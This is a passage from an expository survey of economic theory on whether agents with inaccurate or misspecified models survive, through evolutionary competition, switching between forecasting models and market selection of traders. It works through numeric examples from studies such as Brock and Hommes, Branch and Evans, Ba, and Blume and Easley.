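A longer game or a larger gain from continuing therefore raises the share of coarse reasoners, which would be about 81% with ten moves instead of six. A larger loss lowers their share, which would be 52.5% at l = 1.9. The formula applies only if g(K − 2) is more than 2l, since otherwise a coarse first player would no longer continue at move 5, and this condition also means that coarse reasoners are in the majority.

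### What the mixture depends on

The coarse model dies out in the dollar game, a similar game in which the player who stops takes everything and the other gets nothing. The amount is 1 at the first move and grows by 1 with each move. If nobody stops in a six-move game, the first player gets 8. Coarse reasoners again continue for as long as they can. Against a correct opponent, a coarse reasoner earns nothing and a correct player earns 0.5. Against a coarse opponent, a coarse reasoner earns 3 and a correct player earns 5.5. Correct players therefore earn more, whatever the share of coarse reasoners. He and Libgober conclude that coarse reasoning should be more common where people can gain together than where one person's gain comes at another's expense.

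Even in the centipede game, the prediction of 62.5% depends on people playing as long as their beliefs allow. The same models and payoffs permit other equilibria. For instance, a coarse second player may expect correct first players to stop at once, and plan to stop at move 2 if one of them ever continues. Correct first players then do stop at once, so nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Coarse players may also come to expect the same of each other. He and Libgober use equilibria of this kind to show that neither model can always keep the other out. In the six-move game, they lead to very different long-run shares:

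| How people play | Correct against coarse | Coarse against correct | Coarse against coarse | Long-run share of coarse players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone continues as long as possible | 3.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| Correct players stop at once if they play first against a coarse player | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 100% |
| The same, and coarse players stop at once with each other | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 10% |
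| Everyone always stops at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any share |

He and Libgober focus on the first row, which they consider the natural one to study. That is reasonable for showing that coexistence is possible, but using the exact share as a forecast would require separate evidence about which equilibrium people play.

These advantages also require opponents to recognise which group someone belongs to. If a resident firm couldn't tell an entrant from another resident, it would go on producing 4. An entrant that believed the slope was 0.5 would then settle on an output of about 5.3 and earn about 14.2, less than the residents' 16. He and Libgober explain that if nobody can recognise groups, everyone faces the same mix of opponents, so people who know the game and how others play it can do at least as well as anyone else.

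Economists studying the evolution of preferences, where people differ in what they want instead of what they believe, had already found that recognition matters. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, show that a stable outcome must be efficient if people can see each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium if they can't. He and Libgober's framework reduces to this earlier approach when there is only one game and each model contains a single explanation of it, because a fixed belief about payoffs affects behaviour exactly as a preference would.

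The efficiency result suggests that firms that believe the slope is 0.5 might eventually be displaced. Suppose a new group treated everyone else as the existing firms do, but its members produced only 3 when they met each other. They would earn 18 in those meetings instead of 11.5. He and Libgober rule out some groups of this kind by assuming that people think the game is the same whoever they play.

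Recognition doesn't have to be frequent, and an occasional clear sign of what someone believes can have more effect than constant vague hints. Suppose a firm's beliefs always lead it to produce 4.1, and rivals recognise it only one time in ten. Those rivals cut their output to 3.95 and the rest stay at 4, so the firm earns about 16.01 on average, slightly more than 16. Dekel and colleagues found a related result for Nash equilibria in which any change of action would make a player strictly worse off. Such an equilibrium can become unstable even if people only very rarely see an opponent's preferences perfectly. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that these equilibria remain stable if people instead get a signal that tells them almost nothing, however often they get it.

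Other firms can also copy a visible sign. If rivals cut their output to 3 whenever they see a firm that looks like an entrant, a firm with the correct model could copy the entrants' appearance, produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. If enough firms did this, rivals would stop cutting back and the real entrants would lose their advantage. He and Libgober's framework excludes such imitation because its agents always identify groups correctly.

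The centipede result also requires coarse reasoners to keep a model that fits their experience badly. When they play first, their opponents never stop at moves 2 or 4 and always stop at move 6. Under the coarse model, this has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 15%, yet it happens every time. Someone who counted the stops at each move separately would soon see the pattern and could avoid the loss by stopping at move 5.

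## Does diversity survive if people can switch to a better-fitting model?

Coarse reasoners in the centipede game never consider another way of thinking, but many people do. A forecaster may replace one equation with another, and a farmer may stop relying on last year's price. When everyone can switch models, people keep using different ones only if their own comparisons don't lead them all to the same model.

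### Paying for a better forecast

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) studies a market where producers must decide how much to supply before they know the price. Each producer chooses between a rational forecast, which is accurate but costs money, and a naive forecast, which is free and assumes that the price will be the same as last time. Everyone can see how profitable each forecast has been, and can switch.

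Suppose the producers are farmers. Growing q units costs q²/2, so a farmer who expects a price of 10 grows 10 units. The market price is 30 minus twice the average output, so if everyone expects 10, the price is 10. A farmer who expects f when the price turns out to be p earns (p − f)²/2 less than if she had known the price.

Let Π_R be last season's profit with the rational forecast, before paying its cost C, and Π_N the profit with the naive one. By the logit rule, the share of farmers who buy the rational forecast this season is

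n = exp[β(Π_R − C)] / {exp[β(Π_R − C)] + exp(βΠ_N)}.

As before, β sets how sharply people respond to differences in payoff. Let C be 1 and β be 5. When prices are calm, both forecasts are right, so buying one is a waste of money and only 0.7% of farmers do. Then, after a long calm period, the price happens to be 10.10 for one season:

| Season | Farmers who buy the forecast | Price | Loss from using the naive forecast |
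| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7% | 9.80 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 10.38 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 9.27 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 13% | 11.01 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 93% | 9.95 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 10% | 10.08 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 9.85 | 0.02 |

In season 1, nearly everyone expects a price of 10.10 and grows slightly too much, so the price falls to 9.80. They then expect 9.80 and grow too little, and the price rises to 10.38. At first, each swing is nearly twice as large as the one before. In season 4, farmers who use the naive forecast lose 1.51, more than the rational forecast costs, so 93% of farmers buy the rational forecast for season 5. Their planting brings the price back close to 10. But once prices are calm, the rational forecast isn't worth buying, and the swings begin again.

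Neither forecast disappears for good, because each becomes more attractive when most people use the other. This cycle persists only if farmers respond sharply to profits. With these numbers, small disturbances die out if more than a quarter of farmers buy the rational forecast in calm times, which happens when β is below about 1.1. They also die out if the rational forecast is free, since half the farmers then use it. Brock and Hommes find that prices can become chaotic, fluctuating for ever without repeating a pattern, when the rational forecast is costly, the market is unstable and people switch readily.

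*Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations* (Branch, 2002) lets producers choose an adaptive forecast as well, which takes older prices into account. The market can then be stable if this forecast is free and gives enough weight to past prices. For example, if every farmer moved her forecast only halfway towards the latest price, each price swing would be half the size of the last.

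### When every model leaves something out

Brock and Hommes's farmers can always buy the correct forecast. Branch and Evans (2006), in *Intrinsic heterogeneity in expectation formation*, instead assume that every available forecasting model omits something that affects the price, and that all the models cost the same. People estimate each model as well as possible from the data and choose between models by their average profits. The data depend in turn on which models people use.

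Suppose strawberry growers can see two signals of next season's demand, hotel bookings and household incomes. The signals are equally variable and unrelated, and each grower has time to follow only one. If growers ignored both, a one-unit rise in bookings would raise the price by 3, and a one-unit rise in incomes would raise it by 2. But growers who expect a higher price plant more, which pushes the price down. Let φ be the amount by which the price falls when the average forecast rises by 1.

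If a share n of growers follow bookings and expect each unit to raise the price by b, the average forecast rises by nb. The price then actually rises by 3 − φnb. Growers keep re-estimating b until it matches what happens, so b = 3 − φnb. Solving this, and the same equation for incomes, gives

effect of bookings = 3/(1 + φn), effect of incomes = 2/[1 + φ(1 − n)].

If φ is 2, the effects are as follows:

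| Growers who follow bookings | Effect of bookings on price | Effect of incomes on price | Better signal to follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 0.67 | Bookings |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | Bookings |
| 70% | 1.25 | 1.25 | Equally good |
| All | 1 | 2 | Incomes |

When everyone follows bookings, their planting cancels most of the effect of bookings on the price, so a grower does better by following incomes. Following bookings is likewise more profitable when everyone else follows incomes. The market therefore settles with 70% following bookings and 30% following incomes. Unlike Brock and Hommes's mixtures, this one doesn't depend on anyone choosing the less profitable forecast. Branch and Evans prove that both models stay in use even as people become so responsive to performance that they choose only the best performer.

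This requires strong enough negative feedback, where higher forecasts lower the price. In the example, φ must be above 0.5. If φ were 0.2, bookings would still have an effect of 2.5 even when everyone followed them, so nobody would switch to incomes.

Positive feedback makes agreement more likely. Suppose each one-unit rise in the average forecast raises the price by half a unit (φ = −0.5 in the formulas), as might happen if people buy an asset because they expect its price to rise. If everyone follows bookings, the effect of bookings is 6 and that of incomes is 2. If everyone follows incomes, the effect of bookings is 3 and that of incomes is 4. Whichever signal everyone follows is the better one, so the starting shares determine which model survives. Branch and Evans note that such markets can have more than one equilibrium, but they study only negative feedback.

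Growers in the 70–30 mixture use both signals between them, but their average forecast is still wrong. If everyone could follow both, a one-unit rise in bookings would raise the price by 1 and a one-unit rise in incomes would raise it by 0.67. Instead, each raises it by 1.25, so prices vary too much. If the signals have a variance of 1 and growing costs are as before, a single grower who followed both would earn about 0.78 more per season on average. So the mixture is secure only if following a second signal costs more than that. Branch and Evans defend their assumption by saying that real forecasters leave out variables because they have limited time and data. That is reasonable when dozens of variables matter, but less so when only two do.

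### How far back people look

Growers have to estimate average profits from experience. Branch and Evans simulated growers who kept re-estimating both their forecasting models and the profits from each. When growers gave equal weight to all past profits, the shares using each model gradually settled close to the predicted mixture in runs of 50,000 periods.

When people gave more weight to recent profits, they tended to move together from one model to the other. Branch and Evans ran further simulations of 60,000 periods and discarded the first 10,000. The table gives the share of the remaining periods in which more than 95% of people used the same model, for two values of β:

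| Weight on the latest profit | β = 20 | β = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 74% |

Both models survive in every case, but an observer could easily miss this in the bottom right-hand case. A survey there would usually find almost everyone using one model, and a later survey might find almost everyone using the other. With a weight of 0.05, the latest 14 periods count for about half of the estimate. Few businesses have useful records much longer than that, so where people respond sharply to profits, mass switching may be more realistic than a steady division.

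### Switching only for a clearly better fit

People may also compare models by how well they explain the data. In Ba's theory, a person uses one model at a time and keeps a rival model in mind. She scores each model by the probability it gave to everything she has seen. If π(ω) is the weight she gave at the start to explanation ω, and ℓ(ω) is the probability of the record under that explanation, the model's score is

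Σ π(ω)ℓ(ω),

where the sum runs over all the explanations in the model. The rival's score divided by the current model's score is called the Bayes factor. She switches when it rises above a threshold α, which is greater than 1, and returns only when the old model scores α times as high as the new one. Ba cites the statisticians Kass and Raftery, who recommend 20 as the threshold for strong evidence.

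In one of Ba's examples, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Her average sales are her effort plus her talent, multiplied by the demand for art. An effort of a costs a(a + 0.5). Her true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so an effort of 1 is best and earns her 2.5 on average after subtracting its cost. She is certain about her talent, perhaps wrongly, and estimates demand from her sales.

Suppose she thinks her talent is 0. At an effort of 1 she sells 4, concludes that demand is 4, and raises her effort to 2. She then sells 6, concludes that demand is 3, and goes back to 1. No single level of demand explains both results if her talent is 0, so a model with the correct talent eventually fits better than hers by more than any given threshold, and she abandons her own.

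Now suppose she thinks her talent is 2. At an effort of 1, she concludes that demand is about 1.33, which is too low to justify the effort. At an effort of 0, she sells 2, concludes that demand is 1, and sees no reason to try harder. Her model now predicts her sales perfectly, so the correct model can't fit better. She can keep the wrong model forever, even though she earns 2 instead of 2.5.

Ba uses this difference to explain why overconfidence is more common than underconfidence. Slight underconfidence can also last, but it may do no harm. An artist who thinks her talent is 0.9 chooses an effort of 1, estimates demand at about 2.1, and has no reason to change her effort or her model.

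Ba proves that a wrong model can survive comparison with any rival if its holder can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, where the model perfectly predicts everything she continues to see. If she can't, a slightly different model can replace it, because moving all its predictions a little towards the truth improves the fit. Raising the threshold for switching only delays the switch. People who consider only certain kinds of change to their model, such as a different straight line for demand, may keep less accurate models.

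### Why the correct model can lose

Even if a model would eventually predict perfectly, a person may abandon it before then. Under Ba's second condition, a model can survive any rival only if the explanations that would hold up in a self-confirming equilibrium start with a total weight of at least 1/α, where α is the switching threshold. With a threshold of 20, the minimum is 5%. This result excludes models in which some action would stop the person learning.

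For example, suppose someone is tossing a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.5. Her model treats 40 possible probabilities, including 0.5, as equally likely, while a rival model allows only 0.5. After many tosses, the other 39 values add almost nothing to her model's score, so the rival scores about 40 times as high and she switches. She loses nothing by switching here because the rival is true, but a simple rival that is wrong has the same advantage if it happens to predict everything she sees.

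Ba shows how this could polarise people who follow politics. Suppose, for example, that an issue may favour the left, the right or neither side. Events support the left 70% of the time if the issue favours the left, 30% if it favours the right, and 50% if it favours neither. In truth, it favours neither. A centrist outlet reports events faithfully. A left-wing outlet slants 40% of the events that support the right to the left, so 70% of its stories favour the left. A right-wing outlet does the same for the right.

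A reader with the correct model knows about all three possibilities and about the slant. Suppose she is 99.8% sure that the issue favours the left and splits the rest of her belief equally between the other two possibilities. She prefers the left-wing outlet, where she expects 82% of stories to favour the left. A rival model allows only left or right, with even odds, and assumes that every outlet reports faithfully. If the issue favours the left, this model predicts that 70% of stories will too, which is exactly the share she sees.

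With average luck, the rival model fits 20 times as well after about 90 stories, and she switches. She would have needed about 160 stories to consider "neither" as likely as "left" if she had used the correct model. After that, she keeps reading the left-wing outlet, and its stories match her expectations, so she has no reason to switch back.

Another reader who starts out almost sure of the right can become equally attached to the right-wing outlet. *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (Ba, 2025) proves that as a reader's initial confidence in either side approaches certainty, so does the chance that the two-sided model permanently replaces the correct one. A reader with an open mind is better protected because she reads the central outlet, where half the stories favour each side, and the two-sided model can't explain that.

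### Would it help to average the models?

Ba's agent never combines her models. She could instead give each one a probability and average their predictions. Ba thinks people rarely do this, because they can't assign sensible probabilities to every way of seeing the world, and because rival views may be based on conflicting ideas.

Averaging wouldn't always lead to the truth either. Suppose the seller whose average sales are really 42 minus 4 times the price can charge only 5 or 6. Her simple model puts all its probability on sales being 36 minus 3 times the price. Her broader model gives equal probability to ten demand lines, the true one and nine that are wrong about sales at a price of 6. She gives each model a probability of one half and charges 6 for a long time.

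Both models now predict that she will sell 18 units at that price, and she does. But only a tenth of the broader model's weight was on the true line, so the probability of the simple model rises to about 91%. Averaging across the two models, she expects revenue of about 105.5 from a price of 5 and 108 from a price of 6, so she keeps charging 6, although 5 would bring in 110.

If she can charge any price, however, averaging eventually corrects her. Even a 9% belief in the true line makes her lower the price from 6 to about 5.91. The two lines predict different sales at that price, so she begins to collect evidence that favours the true one. A seller who uses one model at a time and starts with the simple one could stay at exactly 6 and never see that evidence.

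### How much depends on the comparison

Simple models have an advantage because of the way people score them. Ba also considers people who judge each model only by its best-fitting explanation. Suppose someone correctly believes that a coin is fair, and a rival model allows every probability of heads. If 63 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the rival's best explanation makes that record about 30 times as probable as a fair coin does, so she switches even if she requires a ratio of 20. She never switches back, because the rival includes 0.5 and so can't fit worse. The Bayes factor for the same record would favour the rival by less than 4 to 1 if the rival treated every probability of heads as equally likely at the start.

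Ba proves that under this best-explanation rule, whatever the threshold, no model can survive every rival if there is no limit on how flexible rivals can be. If people instead judge each model by its worst explanation, only models with a single explanation can survive every rival, and only if their predictions are perfect where behaviour settles (again excluding models that can stop the person learning). Explaining which errors last therefore requires evidence about how people compare models, as well as which models they consider.

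People might also notice that a model fits badly before they think of a better one. Ba contrasts the Bayes-factor rule with a 2015 study by Cho and Kasa, whose agents test their model directly against the data. Someone who tests a model this way could reject it without having a replacement, whereas Ba's agent keeps hers until she has a rival to compare it with. In Cho and Kasa's study, how quickly learning settles into a self-confirming equilibrium determines which models dominate.

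Early luck can also matter. In another of Ba's examples, a person chooses between two tasks that each actually succeed half the time. Under her model, the first task succeeds 50% of the time if she is lucky by nature and 30% if she isn't, while the second succeeds 40% of the time either way. She initially gives herself a 50% chance of being lucky and tries the first task. A rival model has the correct rates, and her threshold for switching to it is only 1.1.

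If she succeeds, she becomes more confident that she is lucky, which could have led her to a belief that fits her results perfectly. But the success also makes the rival model fit 1.25 times as well as her own, so she switches. If she fails, she moves to the second task, where she learns nothing about her luck and succeeds more often than her model predicts, so she eventually abandons it too. She could have kept her model if she had started with more confidence in her luck.

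### What people do in experiments

Laboratory evidence suggests that people revise their models without fully abandoning the old ones. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) gradually showed participants more of the variables that predicted an outcome. Participants' final models still depended strongly on those they had formed when they could see only some of the variables. This supports Ba's assumption that people are slow to switch, and is harder to reconcile with Branch and Evans's limiting case, in which everyone uses whichever model performs best.

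But reluctance to change models may not be the main reason errors last. In *Learning with Misspecified Models*, Galindo (2023) designed an experiment to compare three possible causes: wrong initial beliefs, learning traps and biased updating. Some participants learned about their own performance and others about someone else's. Biased updating was the main cause. Ba's overconfident artist, by contrast, uses Bayes' rule correctly and keeps her error because her low effort keeps her from seeing the evidence against it. If Galindo's result holds more widely, people may keep their errors even when given a better model and the evidence for it, because they may misread that evidence.

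## Do markets drive out traders with inaccurate beliefs?

People who misread evidence may never change their minds, but they may run out of money if they trade on their beliefs. Economists call this idea the market selection hypothesis. If it is right, prices will eventually reflect accurate beliefs even if nobody learns.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning led them there. In his view, they only need to beat their actual competitors, because "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists could assume firms maximise profits, because firms that happen to do so grow and the rest lose resources. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes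 how others then applied the argument to investors. In 1964, for example, Paul Cootner argued that better forecasters would get richer and pull prices towards assets' true values.

### Betting on a coin

Suppose two traders bet on every toss of a fair coin. One is certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, and the other is certain that it is 0.45. Before each toss they buy tickets that pay a dollar on heads and tickets that pay a dollar on tails. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling a trader's wealth adds the same utility however rich she is. They are also equally patient, so they spend the same share of their wealth on other things each round.

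*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that such traders divide their bets in proportion to their beliefs. The first puts 60% of her money on heads and the second puts 45%. The price of a heads ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is 52.5 cents if they start equally rich.

If a trader gave probability p to the outcome that occurs, and tickets on it cost q, each dollar she bet becomes p/q dollars. Both traders pay the same price, so q cancels when we compare them:

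new wealth ratio = old wealth ratio × p₁/p₂.

Heads multiplies the first trader's relative wealth by 0.6/0.45, or 4/3, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.55, or 8/11, so one of each multiplies it by 32/33. On average, the logarithm of her relative wealth falls by the difference between the two beliefs' KL divergences, which is about 0.015 per toss. Her relative wealth therefore typically halves in about 45 tosses.

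Because of luck, this can take a long time to show. The first trader still has about a 31% chance of being the richer one after 100 tosses, and about a 5% chance after 1,000.

Blume and Easley point out that wealth here follows the same formula as a Bayesian's odds, so the market as a whole behaves like one Bayesian who considers only 0.6 and 0.45 possible. The price therefore approaches 45 cents rather than the correct 50, because this kind of selection can only find the best belief that some trader already holds.

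Because wealth compounds, a trader's survival depends on the growth rate of her wealth, not on her average payoff, which decided success in the earlier evolutionary models. When heads tickets cost 45 cents, someone who puts all her money on heads earns 11% a toss on average, but she loses everything the first time the coin lands tails. Economists have found that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher average returns by taking more risk, but Blume and Easley note that this doesn't show that those traders survive.

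### When beliefs are equally wrong

If the two traders instead believe 0.4 and 0.6, their beliefs fit a fair coin equally badly, so their relative wealth never settles, just as the beliefs of the Bayesian who considered only 0.25 and 0.75 possible never settled. Both traders survive, and the price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever.

A third trader who knew that the coin was fair would drive both of them out if she were equally patient. But suppose the other two keep 95% of their wealth each round and she keeps only about 93.1%, which exactly cancels her advantage. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, she has the same relative wealth as at the start. When there have been many more heads than tails, the trader who believes 0.6 is far richer than she is, and when there have been many more tails, the other trader is. She survives, but the fraction of periods in which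 she owns a substantial share of the wealth shrinks toward zero.

With four or more possible outcomes, the market can completely drive out a trader whose beliefs lie between those of her rivals, even if her beliefs are correct. Blume and Easley explain that the random part of the record of outcomes then follows a random walk in three or more dimensions, which eventually leaves any neighbourhood of its starting point for good.

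### Why attitudes to risk usually don't matter

The coin example assumes logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley (1992) fixed traders' savings rates and found that accurate traders could be driven out of the market if they had the wrong attitude to risk. Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) lets traders decide how much to save as well as what to buy. In this model, if traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only traders whose beliefs are correct, or become correct, survive.

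Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy where nobody can gain, by their own estimate, unless somebody else loses. Competitive markets meet this condition if they are complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible outcome. The theorem also assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits, that people maximise expected utility and discount the future at a constant rate, and that an extra unit of consumption becomes extremely valuable as consumption approaches zero.

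Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that two traders gave to everything that has happened so far, and let β₁ and β₂ be their discount factors, which measure patience. In such an economy, the value of an extra unit of consumption to the first trader, divided by its value to the second, is

constant × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × P₂/P₁.

If the two traders are equally patient and the second trader's beliefs fit better, this ratio grows without limit. The second trader can't consume more than the economy produces, so an extra unit always has some value to her. The ratio can therefore grow without limit only if the first trader's consumption shrinks toward zero. This holds for any attitude to risk that meets the conditions.

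When outcomes are independent and beliefs are fixed, Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index, ln β minus the KL divergence. Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes. Suppose the trader who believes 0.6 keeps 97% of her wealth each round and the one who believes 0.45 keeps 95%. The difference in patience favors the first trader by about 0.021 per toss, while the difference in accuracy favors the second by only 0.015, so the less accurate trader eventually holds almost all the wealth and the price approaches 60 cents.

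### Learning fast enough to survive

Markets can also drive out traders who eventually learn the truth. Suppose one trader knows that the coin is fair and another starts out considering every probability of heads equally likely. They soon make almost the same forecasts. But if they began equally rich, the learner has only about 12% as much wealth as the other trader after 50 heads and 50 tails, and about 1.3% after 5,000 of each. Her errors shrink, but too slowly to stop her share of the wealth from falling toward zero.

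Someone who considers only 0.3 and 0.5 possible, and thinks them equally likely, does much better. Her bets are the same as if she had given half her money to a trader who believed 0.3 and half to one who believed 0.5. The second half grows as fast as the informed trader's money, so she never has less than half as much as that trader. Blume and Easley prove more generally that among Bayesians who consider the truth possible, the market favours those with fewer parameters to learn.

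*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, a type of algorithm from computer science. A learner's regret is how much more the logarithm of her wealth would have grown if she had used the best fixed division of bets in hindsight. A no-regret learner keeps her average regret per round close to zero in the long run, without assuming that any particular process generates the data.

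The ratio of two traders' wealth depends only on their starting wealth and the difference between their regrets. A trader therefore survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount. A Bayesian who considers a finite set of models that includes the true one has bounded expected regret. Even good no-regret algorithms can have regret that grows logarithmically with time, so such a Bayesian drives them out.

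But if the Bayesian's list leaves out the truth, even slightly, her regret grows in proportion to time and any no-regret learner eventually drives her out. Easley and colleagues estimate how long she can keep half the wealth if her closest explanation is wrong by ε:

| Competitor's regret | Longest typical survival time |
| --- | --- |
| Constant | A multiple of 1/ε² |
| Grows like ln T | A multiple of 1/ε³ |
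| Grows like √T | A multiple of 1/ε⁴ |

For example, suppose one trader is certain that a fair coin lands heads 55% of the time, and her rival is the learner who starts out considering every probability of heads equally likely and whose regret grows like the logarithm of time. If heads and tails come up equally often, the first trader stays richer for about 590 tosses. If she instead believes 51%, she stays richer for about 24,000. Her error is a fifth as large and she lasts about 41 times as long, well within the 125 times that the bound in the table allows.

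In one of Easley and colleagues' simulations, a Bayesian trader whose list of candidate models was slightly wrong held at least half the wealth about half the time in the first 10,000 rounds. The simulation ran for a million rounds, and in the last 500,000 her no-regret rival held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

Bayesians who consider the truth possible can also fail if they make small random mistakes in updating. Suppose someone gives new evidence 5% too much weight in half of all rounds and 5% too little in the rest, and makes the opposite error with her old opinion. The errors average zero, but their effects multiply, and 0.95 times 1.05 is only 0.9975. The weight of old evidence therefore typically halves about every 550 rounds, so her beliefs keep reacting to recent luck and never settle.

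Ordinary Bayesians also adapt slowly when the world changes. Suppose a trader considers two possible probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.7, and the coin's true probability switches from 0.7 to 0.3 after 1,000 tosses. She will typically need about another 1,000 tosses to change her mind. Easley and colleagues suggest adding a small amount, 1/t² in round t, to the weight on each probability. By round 1,000 this keeps the weight on 0.3 at about one in a million, so she needs only about 40 tosses. The adjustment does little harm when the process is stable, and her regret stays bounded with high probability.

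### When traders can't bet on what they disagree about

The theorems rely on complete markets because an accurate trader can take an inaccurate one's money only if they can bet on what they disagree about. If two investors agree about how often an insurer makes a loss but disagree about whether fires or floods cause it, they can't bet on that disagreement by trading the insurer's shares.

Coury and Sciubba (2009) prove in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* that when markets are incomplete, there are always some wrong beliefs that a trader can hold and still survive. These beliefs can also affect prices. Suppose a patient investor values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, and correctly expects an asset to pay $100 on average. An impatient investor values that dollar at 90 cents but expects the asset to pay about $105.60. If we ignore risk, both value the asset at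 $95, so neither sells to the other and both survive. If the impatient investor corrected her belief, she would value the asset at $90 and want to sell.

Wrong beliefs can also help investors by making them save more. Blume and Easley show that optimists can come to hold almost all the wealth in an incomplete market this way. Suppose everyone can invest only in a fund that returns 5% a year, and some investors wrongly expect 10%. If they all have square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.94, the best plan is to save about 93% of their wealth each year for those who expect 5%, and 97% for those who expect 10%. Both groups earn the same 5%, but the optimists' wealth relative to the others' doubles about every 15 years. With complete markets, accurate investors could bet against the 10% return and win the optimists' money.

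Even in a complete market, traders may not use every opportunity to bet. Suppose traders can invest in two stalls. An umbrella stall pays its owners $3 on wet days and $1 on dry days, an ice-cream stall pays $1 on wet days and $3 on dry days, and half of all days are wet. Each trader keeps a fixed share of her wealth in each stall, equal to the share of total earnings she expects from it. A trader who thinks 70% of days are wet puts 60% of her wealth in the umbrella stall, and one who thinks 40% are wet puts in 45%.

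When the second trader owns nearly everything, umbrella shares are too cheap. The first trader holds more of them and gains about 4% over one wet day and one dry day. When the first trader owns nearly everything, umbrella shares are too expensive, and the second trader gains about 10% over the same two days. Neither can therefore take over. If they instead bet directly on the weather and adjusted their bets to prices, the first trader would be driven out. Traders can coexist in this way only if they err in opposite directions. A trader who correctly put half her wealth in each stall would drive out both.

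### When caution hurts the accurate trader

In standard expected-utility theory, one number usually describes both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move consumption between periods. Epstein–Zin preferences, which are common in financial economics, separate the two. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, shows that when traders have these preferences, those with accurate beliefs can vanish from a complete market.

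Suppose the economy grows by 20% in good years and not at all in bad years, and the two are equally likely. An investor's wealth grows fastest if she divides her savings equally between claims that pay in good years and claims that pay in bad years. But investors who are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies put more into claims on bad years. Optimism about good years can bring them back to an equal split.

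The table gives an example with two equally patient investors, both with a relative risk aversion of 2 and with preferences that make each save a constant share of her wealth:

| Optimist's estimate of the chance of a good year | Who owns nearly everything | Accurate investor's share in good-year claims | Optimist's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54.5% | Accurate investor | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| 54.5% | Optimist | 47.7% | 50% |
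| 59% | Accurate investor | 45.5% | 50% |
| 59% | Optimist | 50% | 54.5% |

The mild optimist is always closer to 50%, so she takes over. The stronger optimist does better only when the accurate investor is rich, so both survive. With standard preferences, differences in saving would exactly offset these differences in investment, and the accurate investor would win.

Dindo also finds cases where early luck decides which investor takes over the market. These can arise when investors are less cautious than logarithmic utility implies and the one with inaccurate beliefs is a pessimist. Jaroslav Borovička reached similar conclusions about survival using a different method. Dindo finds that the market's failures to drive out inaccurate investors persist after small changes in beliefs or attitudes to risk.

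### Growing economies and enormous crowds

Selection can also fail in a complete market with standard preferences if the economy grows without limit. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that this failure also requires people's relative risk aversion to rise without limit as they get richer. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly people dislike risking a given percentage of their consumption.

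Suppose that at high levels of consumption, each extra unit is worth about 37% as much as the one before. The logarithm of the belief ratio moves against the trader who believes 0.6 by 0.015 a round, so her consumption falls behind that of the trader who believes 0.45 by 0.015 units a round, instead of by 1.5%. After 1,000 rounds, she will be about 15 units behind. If total consumption grows by one unit a round, she will still have about 49% of it, and her share will stay there.

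The theorems also assume a finite number of traders. Suppose half of all wealth belongs to people who know that a coin is fair, and the other half to a crowd who are each certain of a different endless sequence of heads and tails. All have logarithmic utility. On each toss, half the remaining crowd lose everything and the other half double their money, so the crowd's total wealth stays the same as long as anyone is left. A crowd of a million would be gone after about 20 tosses, but an infinite crowd always includes some people who have been right every time, so it keeps its half of the wealth.

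The outcome also depends on attitudes to risk. If everyone has square-root utility, each toss makes the winners in the crowd four times as rich relative to the informed traders. Half the crowd drops out each time, so the crowd's total wealth doubles relative to that of the informed traders and the crowd drives them out. The price is still correct because half of the remaining traders always expect heads next.

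### Survival and influence on prices

Correct prices therefore don't prove that accurate traders have survived. Inaccurate traders can also keep influencing prices after their share of consumption has become negligible. According to Kogan and colleagues, this influence depends on how much their share fluctuates, not on how large it is. Suppose total consumption is a million units and each extra unit is worth 37% as much as the last. Shifting one unit between traders moves a tiny share of the total, but it changes the value of the next unit to the richer traders by a factor of about 2.7, which can move prices substantially. In the model, inaccurate traders can't keep this influence if relative risk aversion stays within fixed limits.

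Prices can even be more accurate than any trader's own opinion. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020) studies traders who learn naively from prices. Suppose the traders who believe 0.6 and 0.45 each bet using a weighted average, with a weight of only 10% on their own belief and 90% on the current price. If the second trader is much richer, the price is close to 45 cents. The first trader then bets as if the probability were 46.5%, which is closer to the truth than her rival's 45%, so she gains wealth. If she becomes too rich, her rival gains the advantage. The price hovers around 49.7 cents, and neither belief disappears.

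### Which ways of reading the news survive

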